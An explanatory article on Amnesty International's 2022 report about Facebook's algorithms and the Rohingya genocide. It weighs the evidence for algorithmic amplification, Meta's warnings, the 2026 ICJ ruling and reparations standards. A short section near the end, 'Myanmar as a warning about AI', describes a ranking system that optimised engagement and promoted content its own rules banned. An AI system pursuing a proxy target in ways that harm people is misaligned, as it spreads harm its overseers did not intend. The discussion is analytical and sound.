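# Amnesty International's 2022 report "The Social Atrocity": Facebook's algorithms, the Rohingya and the claims against Meta

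## What happened to the Rohingya, and why did Facebook come under investigation?

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in western Myanmar. In August 2017, Myanmar's military began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove more than 700,000 of them into Bangladesh. In September 2022, the human rights organisation Amnesty International published *The Social Atrocity*, a report on Facebook's part in the persecution of the Rohingya. Amnesty argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively spread hatred of them, and that Facebook's owner, Meta (called Facebook Inc. until October 2021), owes the survivors a remedy such as compensation.

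The argument depends on three claims that people often merge, and each needs its own evidence: that hatred was common on Facebook, that the algorithms increased its reach, and that this wider reach made the violence worse. The first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

### Persecution before Facebook

Most Rohingya lived in northern Rakhine State, along the border with Bangladesh. Many people in Myanmar's Buddhist majority regard them as illegal immigrants, although Rohingya families have lived in Rakhine for generations. The 1982 Citizenship Law tied full citizenship to membership of recognised "national races". The state did not recognise the Rohingya as one of these, which left most of them stateless. Officials also restricted their movements, marriages and number of children. Army operations in 1978 and again in 1991–92 each drove more than 200,000 people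 into Bangladesh.

Large-scale violence returned in June 2012. Police accused three Muslim men of raping and murdering a Buddhist woman in Rakhine, a mob killed ten Muslims on a bus in revenge, and fighting between Rakhine Buddhists and Rohingya spread through the state. It broke out again in October. About 200 people died. Some 140,000, most of them Rohingya, lost their homes, and many have lived in camps ever since. Only a few percent of people in Myanmar had internet access then, so Facebook can explain little of that year's violence. But officials had begun to use it, and at the start of June Zaw Htay, who worked in the president's office, warned on Facebook that armed Rohingya were crossing the border.

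### How Facebook became the internet in Myanmar

Under military rule in Myanmar, a SIM card had cost hundreds of dollars. The government then opened the telephone market to foreign companies, and from 2014 a card cost about $1.50. Millions of people first used the internet on a cheap smartphone. Shops sold phones with Facebook already installed and often set up the buyer's account, and some operators let customers use Facebook without paying for data. By 2018 Facebook had close to 20 million users in a country of about 53 million people. They read their news on it, and ministries and the army used it to make announcements.

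Buddhist nationalists were among those who gained an audience this way. The best known was Wirathu, a monk from Mandalay who had spent years in prison for inciting violence against Muslims before he was released under an amnesty in 2012. He was a leading figure in Ma Ba Tha, an association of monks and lay people that campaigned for laws to "protect race and religion" and presented Muslims as a threat to the nation. Facebook removed his page in early 2018.

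The state also spread hatred of the Rohingya on Facebook. In late 2016 the office of Aung San Suu Kyi, who led the civilian government, responded to reports that soldiers had raped Rohingya women by posting a graphic on Facebook that read "Fake Rape". The military ran some pages under its own name and others that hid its involvement. The New York Times reported in October 2018 that as many as 700 people had worked on the covert operation, which included pages that looked like fan sites for singers and other celebrities. The head of the armed forces, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing, posted openly. On 1 September 2017, a week into the campaign in Rakhine, he wrote in a post that Amnesty International quotes that "our country has no Rohingya race".

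Ordinary users also posted hate speech, and there is no serious doubt that hatred was widespread on Facebook. In 2018, Reuters journalists found more than 1,000 examples of hate speech on the platform, including posts that called Rohingya and other Muslims dogs (Taipei Times, 2021).

In July 2014 a Facebook post falsely accused two Muslim men in Mandalay of raping a Buddhist girl. Wirathu shared the accusation, riots broke out, and two people died. The authorities temporarily blocked Facebook to stop the unrest. The riots showed how quickly a false story on Facebook could lead to killing, and Amnesty counts them among the warnings Meta received. They are not direct evidence about the 2017 violence against the Rohingya, because the victims were not Rohingya and Mandalay is far from Rakhine.

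### The campaign of 2017

In October 2016 a Rohingya armed group, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army (ARSA), attacked border police posts in northern Rakhine. The army responded with what it called clearance operations, which drove tens of thousands of people into Bangladesh. On 25 August 2017 ARSA attacked about 30 police posts and an army base, killing around a dozen members of the security forces. The army began a far larger operation the same day.

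Myanmar soldiers, with police and, in some places, armed local civilians, shot Rohingya villagers, burned hundreds of villages, raped women and girls, and tortured men and boys in detention, according to Amnesty International. *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* (deHahn, 2026) quotes the judges' references to "widespread indiscriminate shooting" and the "burning of people in houses". Human Rights Watch counted 362 villages burned in whole or in part, and the judges credited evidence that 1,834 women and girls were raped, according to *The Rewind* (Klasfeld, 2026). More than 80 per cent of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine fled to Bangladesh. Including those who fled earlier or later, about 1.2 million refugees now live there, most of them in the crowded camps of Cox's Bazar, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar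 committed genocide* (2026).

Estimates of the dead differ widely, partly because Myanmar kept independent investigators out of the area:

| Source of the estimate | Deaths | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar's military | about 400 | first days of the campaign; it described nearly all the dead as insurgents |
| Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity | at least 6,700 | violent deaths in the first month, from surveys in the refugee camps |
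| UN Fact-Finding Mission | up to 10,000 | the clearance operations; a conservative estimate |
| International Court of Justice | about 10,000 | Rohingya killed by Myanmar's forces |
| Survey of refugees led by the researcher Mohshin Habib | about 24,000 | projected from interviews in the camps |

Most later accounts use the figure of 10,000. Verfassungsblog (2026), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the UN investigators meant it as a cautious estimate, and the law scholar Jamie Rowen told Klasfeld that the true numbers are probably higher.

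### The first investigations of Facebook

The UN Human Rights Council had set up the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar in March 2017, before the worst of the violence. Its three experts reported in August and September 2018, and called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. They also examined Facebook, and described the role of social media as "significant" in a country where, for most users, "Facebook is the Internet".

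The Mission reported one post to Facebook several times and judged the response "slow and ineffective". The post called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for supposedly cooperating with the Mission, and repeatedly added the word "Muslim". Users shared it more than 1,000 times, and some commenters called for his death.

Press reports have often stated the Mission's conclusion more strongly than the Mission did. The Taipei Times, for example, reported UN investigators as saying that Facebook had played a key role in spreading hate speech that fuelled the violence. In its written findings, the Mission wrote that the extent to which Facebook posts had led to discrimination and violence offline still needed independent and thorough examination. Facebook had told the Mission that it could not supply figures on hate speech for Myanmar alone, and the Mission had no information on how the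 platform's algorithms worked. It could therefore document what people had posted and how poorly the company had responded to complaints, but it could not determine whether the ranking of posts had made the hatred spread further.

On the day the Mission published its first findings, Facebook removed 18 accounts and 52 pages linked to the military, including Min Aung Hlaing's. Together they had almost 12 million followers. The company had also commissioned BSR, an American consultancy on corporate responsibility, to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar, and it published the assessment on 5 November 2018. BSR interviewed about 60 people and found that some users had used Facebook to spread hate and cause harm. It recommended that the company enforce its rules more strictly, employ more staff who knew the country, and preserve evidence for future trials.

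When he announced the assessment, Facebook manager Alex Warofka accepted BSR's conclusion that before 2018 the company had not done enough to stop people from using the platform "to foment division and incite offline violence". Critics of Meta quote this admission most often. It concerns a failure to prevent misuse by others, and Warofka did not concede that Facebook's own systems had promoted the hatred.

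BSR had not looked into that possibility in any depth either. In a 2021 paper for Harvard's Carr Center, Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal criticised the assessment for leaving out the algorithms that decide what users see. Other critics objected that it focused more on future risks, such as the election due in 2020, than on what had happened in 2017.

### What Amnesty added

Amnesty took up the question that the UN Mission and BSR had left open. From February to June 2022, its researchers interviewed ten Rohingya and twelve other people, including experts and former Meta staff. They also analysed the Facebook Papers, internal company documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed to the US Congress in 2021. The interviews with Rohingya could establish what people had seen and suffered but not how Facebook had ranked posts in 2017, so Amnesty relied chiefly on the documents for that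 part of its case.

Amnesty International's argument centers on what it calls content-shaping algorithms, the systems that rank the posts in a user's news feed and recommend further posts, videos, pages and groups. They predict which items a user will react to, comment on, share or watch, activity the industry calls engagement. They show posts with high predicted engagement more prominently because people who stay longer on the platform see more advertisements. According to Amnesty, inflammatory posts tend to draw the most engagement, so the algorithms gave hatred of the Rohingya extra reach, or amplification, and Meta thereby "substantially contributed" to the abuses.

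If so, much of what Meta had done since 2018 failed to address the main problem. The company had mainly improved its content moderation, which involves finding posts that break the rules and deleting them or showing them to fewer people. In mid-2014, it had only one Burmese-speaking moderator covering Myanmar, based in Dublin. Amnesty objects that even a well-staffed moderation team deals with harmful posts one at a time, while the ranking system keeps promoting new ones.

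### The genocide case against Myanmar

On 11 November 2019, The Gambia, a mainly Muslim country in West Africa, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the UN's court for disputes between states. It accused Myanmar of breaching the Genocide Convention of 1948 and had the backing of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. In July 2022 the Court rejected Myanmar's objections to its jurisdiction.

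Facebook was involved in the dispute from early on because it held evidence. The Gambia asked an American court for posts that the company had deleted, and Facebook refused to provide them, citing US privacy law. In September 2021 Judge Zia Faruqui ordered the company to hand them over. According to Dawn, he wrote that locking the material away would waste a chance to learn "how disinformation begat genocide". A more senior judge overturned the order that December.

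The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of crimes in the country, also gave both sides in the genocide case in The Hague nine analytical reports, including one on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. The Gambia used the Mechanism's work to argue that the military had deliberately produced and spread such material, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. At the hearings in January 2026, The Gambia's lawyers described hate campaigns that the military had run through fake Facebook accounts, Hunt (2026) reported in *International Court*. One of the lawyers, Jessica Jones, cited an August 2017 Facebook video in which a soldier encouraged genocidal violence, according to Johnson (2026) in *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ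 hears*. The human rights advocate Matthew Smith told TRT World that a senior Meta executive had also confirmed in an affidavit that the company took down Min Aung Hlaing's page for promoting hate and violence.

On 19 November 2026 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, rejecting its defence that its forces had fought a legitimate operation against insurgents. This was the first time the Court had found a state responsible for committing genocide. The acts included killings, serious bodily and mental harm, and measures to prevent births. Genocide also requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part. Velez (2026), in *Myanmar*, explains that the judges found this intent to be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Velez was writing for the International Commission of Jurists, an association of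 lawyers separate from the Court.

The Court ordered Myanmar to prosecute those responsible, let the Rohingya return safely and pay compensation, the amount of which will be set in a later phase. Myanmar must report on its measures within two years, according to the IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. The ruling is binding, but the Court can enforce it only through the UN Security Council. Myanmar's government called the decision unfair and a "great disappointment", as AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) reported.

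The International Court of Justice's judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) includes eight paragraphs headed "Facebook military network", within a longer passage on hate speech. The judges returned to anti-Rohingya hate speech among the factors relevant to genocidal intent. According to LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026), the Court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts. However, by fourteen votes to one, the judges found no breach by Myanmar over direct and public incitement to genocide by private persons in northern Rakhine.

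The judgment gives Amnesty's case limited support. It strengthens the link between hate speech and the atrocities, but its section on Facebook concerns the military's use of the platform. Meta was not a party to the proceedings. The Court can rule only on the responsibility of states, and its compensation order binds only Myanmar.

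## How strong is the evidence that Facebook's algorithms spread the hatred?

### How ranking by engagement can favour abuse

When a user opened Facebook in 2017, the ranking system scored each post it could show. It estimated the probability that the user would like the post, comment on it or share it, multiplied each probability by a weight reflecting how much the company valued that action, and added the results. The posts with the highest scores generally went to the top of the feed.

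Such a system can promote hatred without recognising it. It is enough that people react to hateful posts more often, or in ways that carry more weight. Suppose that a like counts 1, a comment 5 and a share 10. These weights are invented, and so are the probabilities in the table:

| Post | Like | Comment | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25 |
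| Abusive rumour | 4% | 6% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.64 |
| Same rumour, with objectors replying | 4% | 8% | 3% | 0.04 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.74 |

The rumour gets fewer than half as many likes as the neutral post but scores more than twice as high. Users who reply to object push it higher, because the formula counts an angry reply the same as any other comment. More people see the post in its higher position, and some of them comment too.

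The result depends heavily on the weights. If a comment and a share each counted only as much as a like, the neutral post and the original rumour would score almost the same, 0.12 and 0.13. Only fragments of the weights that Facebook used in Myanmar up to August 2017 are public. The Washington Post reported in 2021, based on internal documents, that from 2017 an emoji reaction such as the angry face counted as much as five likes.

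### Evidence from Myanmar

The earliest sign that something like this happened in Myanmar comes from 2014. After the Mandalay riots, Facebook supported a local campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", by releasing stickers that users could post under hateful content, with messages such as "Think before you share". Matt Schissler, an academic then based in Yangon, later told the journalists Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang that the algorithms had counted the stickers as a sign that people enjoyed a post, and so had made it more popular. He was describing the objectors' effect from the table. But Amnesty International takes this account from the journalists' book, and gives no figures on how widely posts spread with and without stickers.

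Publishers also had a financial reason to post provocative content. Instant Articles, a Facebook programme that reached Myanmar in 2016, let websites publish directly on the platform and earn advertising income that rose with clicks and views. According to research by Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked in Myanmar at the time, established media ran six of the country's ten most engaging websites on Facebook in 2015, but only two in 2017 and none in 2018, as fake news and clickbait sites replaced them.

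Rio told Amnesty that many such sites spread stories about Muslims hiding weapons in mosques, and that some of the owners did it only for the money. But the rankings cover all engagement, including with articles that had nothing to do with the Rohingya. Millions of people also joined Facebook in those years, so the payments may explain only part of the change.

Amnesty's witnesses remember Facebook's feed rewarding the worst posts. An international aid worker, whom Amnesty calls Michael, spoke to a local journalist after he was evacuated from Rakhine in 2017. Users were soon sharing a picture of his passport along with calls to kill him. He recalled that the comments with the most reactions appeared first and were the vilest. David Madden, who founded the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, said "there was a system to game" and described how fast dangerous posts spread.

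These accounts fit the mechanism, but the witnesses could see only what reached people's screens. They could not tell whether a post was widespread because Facebook had promoted it or because so many people in Myanmar agreed with it.

### The internal documents

The Facebook Papers were supposed to fill this gap. Amnesty acknowledges that most of them date from after 2017.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2020 that Facebook researchers had in 2016 found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the platform. The researchers concluded that Facebook's own recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups. This is good evidence that the company knew, a year before the campaign in Rakhine, that its tools could build an audience for extremists. It is weaker evidence that the tools favoured extremists, because recommendations may have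 accounted for a similar share of joins to other kinds of group.

Several staff memos are blunter. In August 2019, an employee wrote of "compelling evidence" that virality, recommendations and the pursuit of engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on Facebook, and added: "The mechanics of our platform are not neutral." In a March 2020 memo, a staff member argued on ethical grounds, without adding measurements, that ranking and recommending content made the company responsible for any harm it caused.

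A memo from December 2019 is more useful because it mentions experiments. Facebook ranked posts partly by predicting what a user would share. When staff removed those predictions in tests, the company's measures of misinformation and hate improved. The author also confirmed that a comment expressing dislike could count in a post's favour. But the author wrote "The honest answer is we don't know" about the effects of virality in places where people already believe the worst about a vulnerable ethnic group.

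The most direct internal evidence from Myanmar concerns a video featuring the nationalist monk Wirathu, which Facebook staff investigated in 2020, two years after the company banned him. More than 70 per cent of its views came from "chaining", in which Facebook suggests or automatically plays another video after the one a user chose. As Fortune (2022) pointed out, these viewers had not gone looking for it.

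According to the same document, chaining accounted for 53 per cent of all the time people in Myanmar spent on Facebook video. The Wirathu video therefore seems to have got more of its audience from recommendations than videos there usually did, although its figure is a share of views and the 53 per cent is a share of time. The document shows that the algorithms promoted a leading anti-Rohingya figure in Myanmar, but this was three years after the expulsions.

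### Why Amnesty thinks moderation cannot solve the problem

Two figures about hate speech on Facebook measure different things, though they appear to contradict each other. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the US Senate in October 2020 that, of the hate speech the company took down, its systems had found about 94 per cent before users reported it. In an internal document from around July 2019, an employee estimated that Facebook took action against only about 2 per cent of all hate speech on the platform.

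The 94 per cent and 2 per cent figures can both be true. If Facebook removed 200 of 10,000 hateful posts, and its software found 188 of those 200 before anyone complained, it would have detected 94 per cent of what it removed while removing only 2 per cent of the total. Meta responded in 2021 that the better measure was how often people saw hate speech, which it put at about five in every 10,000 views of content. All of these figures are global, and none describes Myanmar in 2017.

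Facebook was also slow to respond to reports. In 2017, Rio and her colleagues tested how long it took to answer reports from Myanmar. When it reviewed the content at all, it usually took more than 48 hours, and a post could go viral in that time. Amnesty concludes that even well-funded moderation would probably not have been enough without a change to how Facebook ranked content.

This is plausible, but nobody tried the same algorithms with competent moderation, so it is impossible to know how much harm that would have prevented. As late as April 2018, according to Frenkel and Kang, Facebook had five Burmese speakers to moderate content for 18 million users. One Rohingya teacher told Amnesty that he had reported posts more than 100 times since 2014 without any result.

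### Did the algorithms increase the reach of hatred before August 2017?

Hateful posts were popular. The UN Fact-Finding Mission documented more than 150 public accounts, pages and groups that regularly spread hate speech against Muslims. In one post it cited, the meteorologist Tun Lwin called for unity against a "common enemy". By August 2018 the post had 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares.

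A post can spread widely because its author has many followers or paid to promote it, so popularity alone doesn't show that Facebook's algorithms amplified it. By the end of 2017, Min Aung Hlaing's personal page had about 1.3 million followers and his office page about 2.7 million. The military and Ma Ba Tha also paid Facebook to promote their pages and posts. To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would need to compare what people saw with what they would have seen in a feed that did not rank by engagement.

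Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's algorithmic selection with a chronological feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each of 806 American users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The algorithm's selection expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Readers felt worse about their opponents after seeing it. They did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had selected, which counts against the defence that it merely gave people what they wanted.

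The best-known experiment on Facebook itself had more mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, gave a random group of American users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 presidential election. They saw less uncivil content, as Amnesty's argument would predict. But they also saw more political posts and more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes did not measurably change.

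Other researchers later objected that Facebook had temporarily changed its normal feed during the experiment to limit misinformation, which made the comparison harder to interpret. The result still weakens the case for a chronological feed as the remedy. Such a feed favours whoever posts most often, and in Myanmar the military had hundreds of people posting.

Newer research makes it more credible that feed algorithms affect attitudes. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which rankings that combined personalisation with rewards for engagement increased polarisation and the consumption of extreme content. The paper also describes a test in which researchers used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds. Moving posts full of partisan animosity up the feed made users more hostile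 to the other side, and moving them down made users less hostile.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings in an experiment with 9,386 social media users in 2024. The alternatives reduced polarisation, but seven of the ten outcomes chosen in advance, including support for partisan violence, showed no significant effect.

It is unclear how far this evidence applies to Myanmar before August 2017. Facebook already ranked posts by predicted engagement then, the German finding dates from 2016, and people probably tended to react to outrage before 2018 too. But in January 2018 Facebook rebuilt its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", giving more weight to comments and to sharing among users. The memos of 2019 and 2020 therefore describe a somewhat different system from the one in use before August 2017.

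The algorithms probably gave anti-Rohingya posts extra reach before the campaign. Nobody outside Meta can say whether they added 5 per cent to the audience or doubled it. Ten years after the sticker campaign, Schissler still listed among the open questions how many people Facebook had shown particular hostile images to, and why its algorithms had promoted them. Meta may hold records that could answer these questions, but it has declined to discuss the period while it is in litigation.

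### Did the extra reach make the violence worse?

The evidence is weakest on whether Facebook's algorithms spread the hatred. In 2018, TIME said Facebook's effect on the military campaign was impossible to quantify for lack of data, and that is still largely true.

The closest thing to a direct test is the economist Tähtinen's *When Facebook Is the Internet* (2024). Most people in Myanmar went online through Facebook on their phones, so Tähtinen used differences in mobile coverage as a stand-in for access to the platform and compared them with the pattern of conflict. Access was generally not associated with more frequent or more intense conflict. The exception was the Rohingya crisis, where "suggestive evidence" linked access to a slightly higher probability of conflict.

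This result is hard to interpret as evidence for or against the algorithms' role. Phone coverage measures whether people could use Facebook at all, so the study cannot separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the rest of the platform. Because it compares local coverage, it could also miss any hatred that Facebook stirred up among the generals or the infantry divisions the army brought into Rakhine from other parts of the country. One infantryman posted to his 5,000 followers on 26 August 2017 about the danger from "Muslim dogs".

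Research elsewhere shows that social media and ethnic violence can be linked. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that attacks on refugees in Germany rose more in places with heavy Facebook use when anti-refugee posts were common, and that this pattern weakened during internet and Facebook outages. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that the Russian social network VK increased ethnic hate crime in cities where nationalism was already strong. *Technology of Liberation or Control* associates internet access in Myanmar after the 2021 coup with more political violence in the long run. None of these studies isolates the effect of a ranking algorithm, and the German and Russian ones concern crimes by civilians.

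Amnesty relies partly on a comparison with Rwanda. In an early version of a study, David Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that killings there were 65 to 77 per cent higher in villages that received the hate radio station RTLM. In the version published in 2014, he attributed about a tenth of participation in the genocide to the station. That would still mean a terrible number of deaths, but most of the violence would have had other causes.

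The army would very probably have attacked the Rohingya without Facebook. The campaign in Rakhine was mainly a military operation, and the army had already carried out two mass expulsions of Rohingya before Myanmar had any public internet. In 2017 it had orders, weapons and, after ARSA's attacks, a pretext. Facebook was not the only channel for incitement either. Wirathu also spread his views through books and sermons, and in November 2016 state media published an opinion piece that called the Rohingya "human fleas", according to Amnesty.

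Facebook may have affected the scale of the violence and the public's tolerance of it. Some local civilians joined the attacks, and most people in Myanmar supported the army. Rio makes this argument in a 2020 case study, available from the Toda Peace Institute (2025). Amnesty quotes her as saying that it is difficult to tie the events of 2017 to individual posts, but that years of campaigning by the military and Ma Ba Tha "undoubtedly played a part in creating an enabling environment". Public support for the army is evidence for this view, though decades of state propaganda before Facebook could also explain much of that support.

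Activists documented a more immediate connection in September 2017, when chain messages warned Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack. Mobs then damaged Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in central Myanmar. People forwarded the messages to one another on Facebook Messenger, a private chat service, so the episode implicates a Facebook product but not the news feed's ranking.

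Schissler (2024), in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, objects that many people now treat the causal link between Facebook and the genocide as an established fact, though he does not exonerate the company. He argues that researchers have focused too narrowly on posts about the Rohingya and neglected "in-group policing", the public shaming and threatening of people in the majority who might have objected. Users circulated pictures of supposed traitors in Rakhine from 2012 onwards, and in 2014 they targeted peace activists. If such posts frightened potential opponents into silence, Facebook may have made the violence easier without persuading anyone to hate. This fits what happened to Michael, but no one has measured this effect either.

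### Myanmar as a warning about AI

The case has since been used in arguments about artificial intelligence. In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that Facebook's algorithms, unlike a printing press or a radio set, chose what to transmit. He says they learned by trial and error that outrage kept people on the platform, although no one at the company had told them to promote it. He therefore assigns them part of the blame for the ethnic cleansing. Schissler notes that Myanmar has become an influential template for explaining other cases and for proposing solutions to problems with AI.

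The evidence partly supports this claim. Facebook's staff described a system that optimized for a measurable target, engagement, and as a result promoted material that the company's own rules prohibited. AI safety researchers worry about the same kind of failure in more capable systems, and the experiments on Twitter suggest that the problem is not unique to Facebook.

But when Harari emphasizes the algorithms' choices, he can obscure the people who made engagement the target, set the algorithms' weights and expanded Facebook in Myanmar with almost no one who could read Burmese. Writers who present the violence of 2017 as a genocide that an algorithm helped to cause are also relying on an effect whose size nobody has established.

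## Why does Amnesty say Meta owes reparations, and how has Meta answered?

Amnesty argues that Meta owes the Rohingya a remedy under a standard that applies when a company has substantially increased the risk of harm. Meeting this standard does not require an exact figure for the algorithms' effect, and it is easier than showing that the harm would not have happened without the company. The standard comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and from guidance by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Neither is binding law, so a company can owe a remedy under them that no court could order it to provide.

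### When a company owes a remedy

What a company should do depends on how closely its conduct is connected to the harm:

| Connection | Meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its actions alone produce the harm | Stop, and repair the harm |
| Contributing | It produces the harm together with others, or substantially facilitates or encourages harm by others | Stop contributing, and help repair the harm |
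| Directly linked | The harm is connected to its products or services, but too loosely to count as a contribution | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm |

Amnesty does not accuse Meta of causing the atrocities alone, so the dispute is over whether Meta contributed to them or was only directly linked to them. Of the two, only contributing obliges a company to provide a remedy. John Ruggie, the Harvard professor who wrote the Guiding Principles, said companies fall on a continuum between the two, depending on three factors: how far the company enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, how far it knew or should have known about it, and the quality of its efforts to reduce it. Under the OECD guidance, a contribution must also be substantial, and creating general conditions in which others can do harm is not enough.

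Amnesty International applies this test to two kinds of harm, the violence against the Rohingya and the discrimination they suffered through the spread of hatred itself. A company can contribute to discrimination even if nobody who read the posts went on to attack anyone.

### Did Facebook enable or encourage the harm?

Facebook gave anyone in Myanmar access to a mass audience. Amnesty can show this without evidence about how posts were ranked, but providing that access may amount only to the general conditions that the OECD guidance excludes. Amnesty therefore relies mainly on the argument that Facebook's algorithms promoted hateful posts and delivered them to the people most likely to act on them. This argument depends on the disputed evidence of amplification and also goes beyond it, because Facebook predicted who would react to a post, and someone likely to comment on a hateful post was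 not necessarily likely to join an attack.

Facebook's payments to clickbait publishers, and the money it took from the military and Ma Ba Tha to promote their posts, are easier to separate from the ranking. Amnesty has no direct proof of the advertising payments and relies on Victoire Rio's research. It points out that a company can contribute to harm under the UN standard without profiting from it. Facebook banned advertising linked to the military only in February 2021, two and a half years after removing Min Aung Hlaing's pages. Selling promotion to the military and Ma Ba Tha helped them more actively than hosting their posts did, although it is unclear how many people saw paid posts that attacked the Rohingya.

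### What Meta knew

The warnings began in November 2012, when Htaike Htaike Aung of MIDO, a Myanmar digital rights organisation, raised concerns about hate speech with Facebook's global policy director at a conference in Baku. She repeated them in Bali a year later. In November 2013 the journalist and academic Aela Callan took the problem to a vice-president at the company's headquarters in California. According to David Madden, the executive showed little interest because the company saw Myanmar as a huge opportunity for growth.

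In March 2014 Matt Schissler described dehumanising posts and doctored photographs to six Facebook employees on a conference call. Activists gained access to a private Facebook group where they could alert the company to emergencies. According to Frenkel and Kang, they used it to warn of the rumours that preceded the July riots in Mandalay, but got no reply. When the authorities blocked Facebook, Schissler contacted the company and heard back immediately.

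On 17 March 2015 Schissler gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters on how hate speech on the platform was getting people killed in Myanmar. Over lunch an employee asked him whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide, and he said it was a real possibility. In May, Madden told staff that Facebook risked becoming in Myanmar what hate radio had been in Rwanda. He repeated the comparison in January 2017, at a meeting that he and Rio joined remotely, and added that the company's systems for finding and removing dangerous posts did not work. In June 2017, two months before the army's campaign, Rio asked a visiting Facebook delegation for a better way to report emergencies. She laughed when a member of the delegation told her that the ordinary reporting button was fastest and took six hours on average.

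These accounts come mostly from the people who gave the warnings, but there are many, with dates and places, and journalists had published several before Amnesty did. They make foreseeability the strongest part of Amnesty's case. They show that people repeatedly warned the company that hatred on its platform could end in mass violence, which is true whether or not the algorithms made the hatred spread further.

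It is less certain that Meta knew its algorithms were adding to the danger in Myanmar. Amnesty cites two studies by company researchers. A 2012 experiment altered the feeds of 689,003 users and found that emotions could spread between users, and a 2015 study found that the feed showed people fewer opposing political views. But the emotional effect was tiny, users' own choices limited what they saw more than the algorithm did, and neither study was about ethnic hatred. The company's 2016 finding on extremist groups in Germany is more relevant.

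Amnesty concedes that the researchers had not framed these studies in terms of human rights, but argues that Meta would have made the connection if it had assessed the risks properly. In a 2025 complaint to the US securities regulator, *Submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission*, Amnesty and two partners also allege that Meta told investors in 2016 and 2017 that its algorithms did not cause polarisation, although an internal study had found the opposite.

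### What Meta did about the risk

Before 2017, Meta translated its rules into Burmese and supported the "flower speech" stickers, which may have made hateful posts more visible. In 2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator. In June 2018 it told US legislators that it had added "dozens" of Burmese-speaking reviewers over the previous two years, which is hard to reconcile with the five that Frenkel and Kang counted that April. Meta has never disclosed how many it had during the 2017 campaign. A former employee told Amnesty that Facebook was reluctant to hire country-specific staff and did so only for countries it considered important.

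The UN Fact-Finding Mission reported a post calling a human rights defender a "national traitor" four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. The Mission also emailed an official company address but got no answer. Facebook removed the post several weeks later, after the investigators asked a contact there for help. Months afterwards, the investigators found at least 16 copies still in circulation.

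In March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness tested whether Facebook's screening had improved. It took eight examples of hate speech against the Rohingya from the UN Mission's reports and submitted them as advertisements in Burmese. Facebook approved all eight. This undermines the claim that the company had solved the problem since 2017, because it should have recognised these examples. The result is weak evidence about moderation in 2017 itself.

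Amnesty also argues that Meta could have weakened the algorithms themselves. The company has emergency controls, known as "break the glass" measures, that switch off or reduce the features that make posts spread. It used them around the 2020 US presidential election and the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. In Myanmar, it turned off the feature that automatically led viewers from one video to the next, after staff found that this was how Wirathu's video got its audience. Amnesty found no sign of similar measures there before the 2017 violence.

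The absence of these controls is not conclusive, because Amnesty itself says Meta developed them "in recent years", and they may not have existed in their later form in 2017. Meta could still have changed its ranking in Myanmar in other ways. How much that would have helped depends on how much the ranking had added to the spread of hatred, so this criticism, unlike the criticism of Meta's moderation, relies on the disputed evidence.

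### Was the contribution substantial?

Amnesty calls Meta's contribution substantial mainly because Facebook's algorithms promoted incitement. It also cites Facebook's dominance in Myanmar, Meta's failure to assess the risks, and the severity of the consequences. A critic could accept all the warnings and moderation failures and still conclude that Meta was only directly linked to the harm, rather than a contributor to it, because it offered a general-purpose service that others misused and was slow to stop them. Meta's 2018 admission that it had not done enough to prevent misuse is consistent with that view. BSR's assessment did not directly address whether Facebook had contributed to the harm.

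Ruggie offered a way to answer the critic without relying on the algorithms. In November 2018 he wrote that a company like Facebook might get even very serious cases wrong once or twice without realising, but if it persistently refused to make substantial changes, the conclusion that it was contributing to harm became "inescapable". Facebook was warned for almost five years and changed little, which comes close to persistent refusal.

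Amnesty therefore has a strong case that Meta contributed to the discrimination against the Rohingya, even if the algorithms' effect was modest. Its case that Meta contributed to the killings and expulsions is plausible but weaker. That case depends on whether Meta substantially increased the risk of violence that the army was already able and willing to commit, and nobody has measured that increase.

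### The refugees' request for schools

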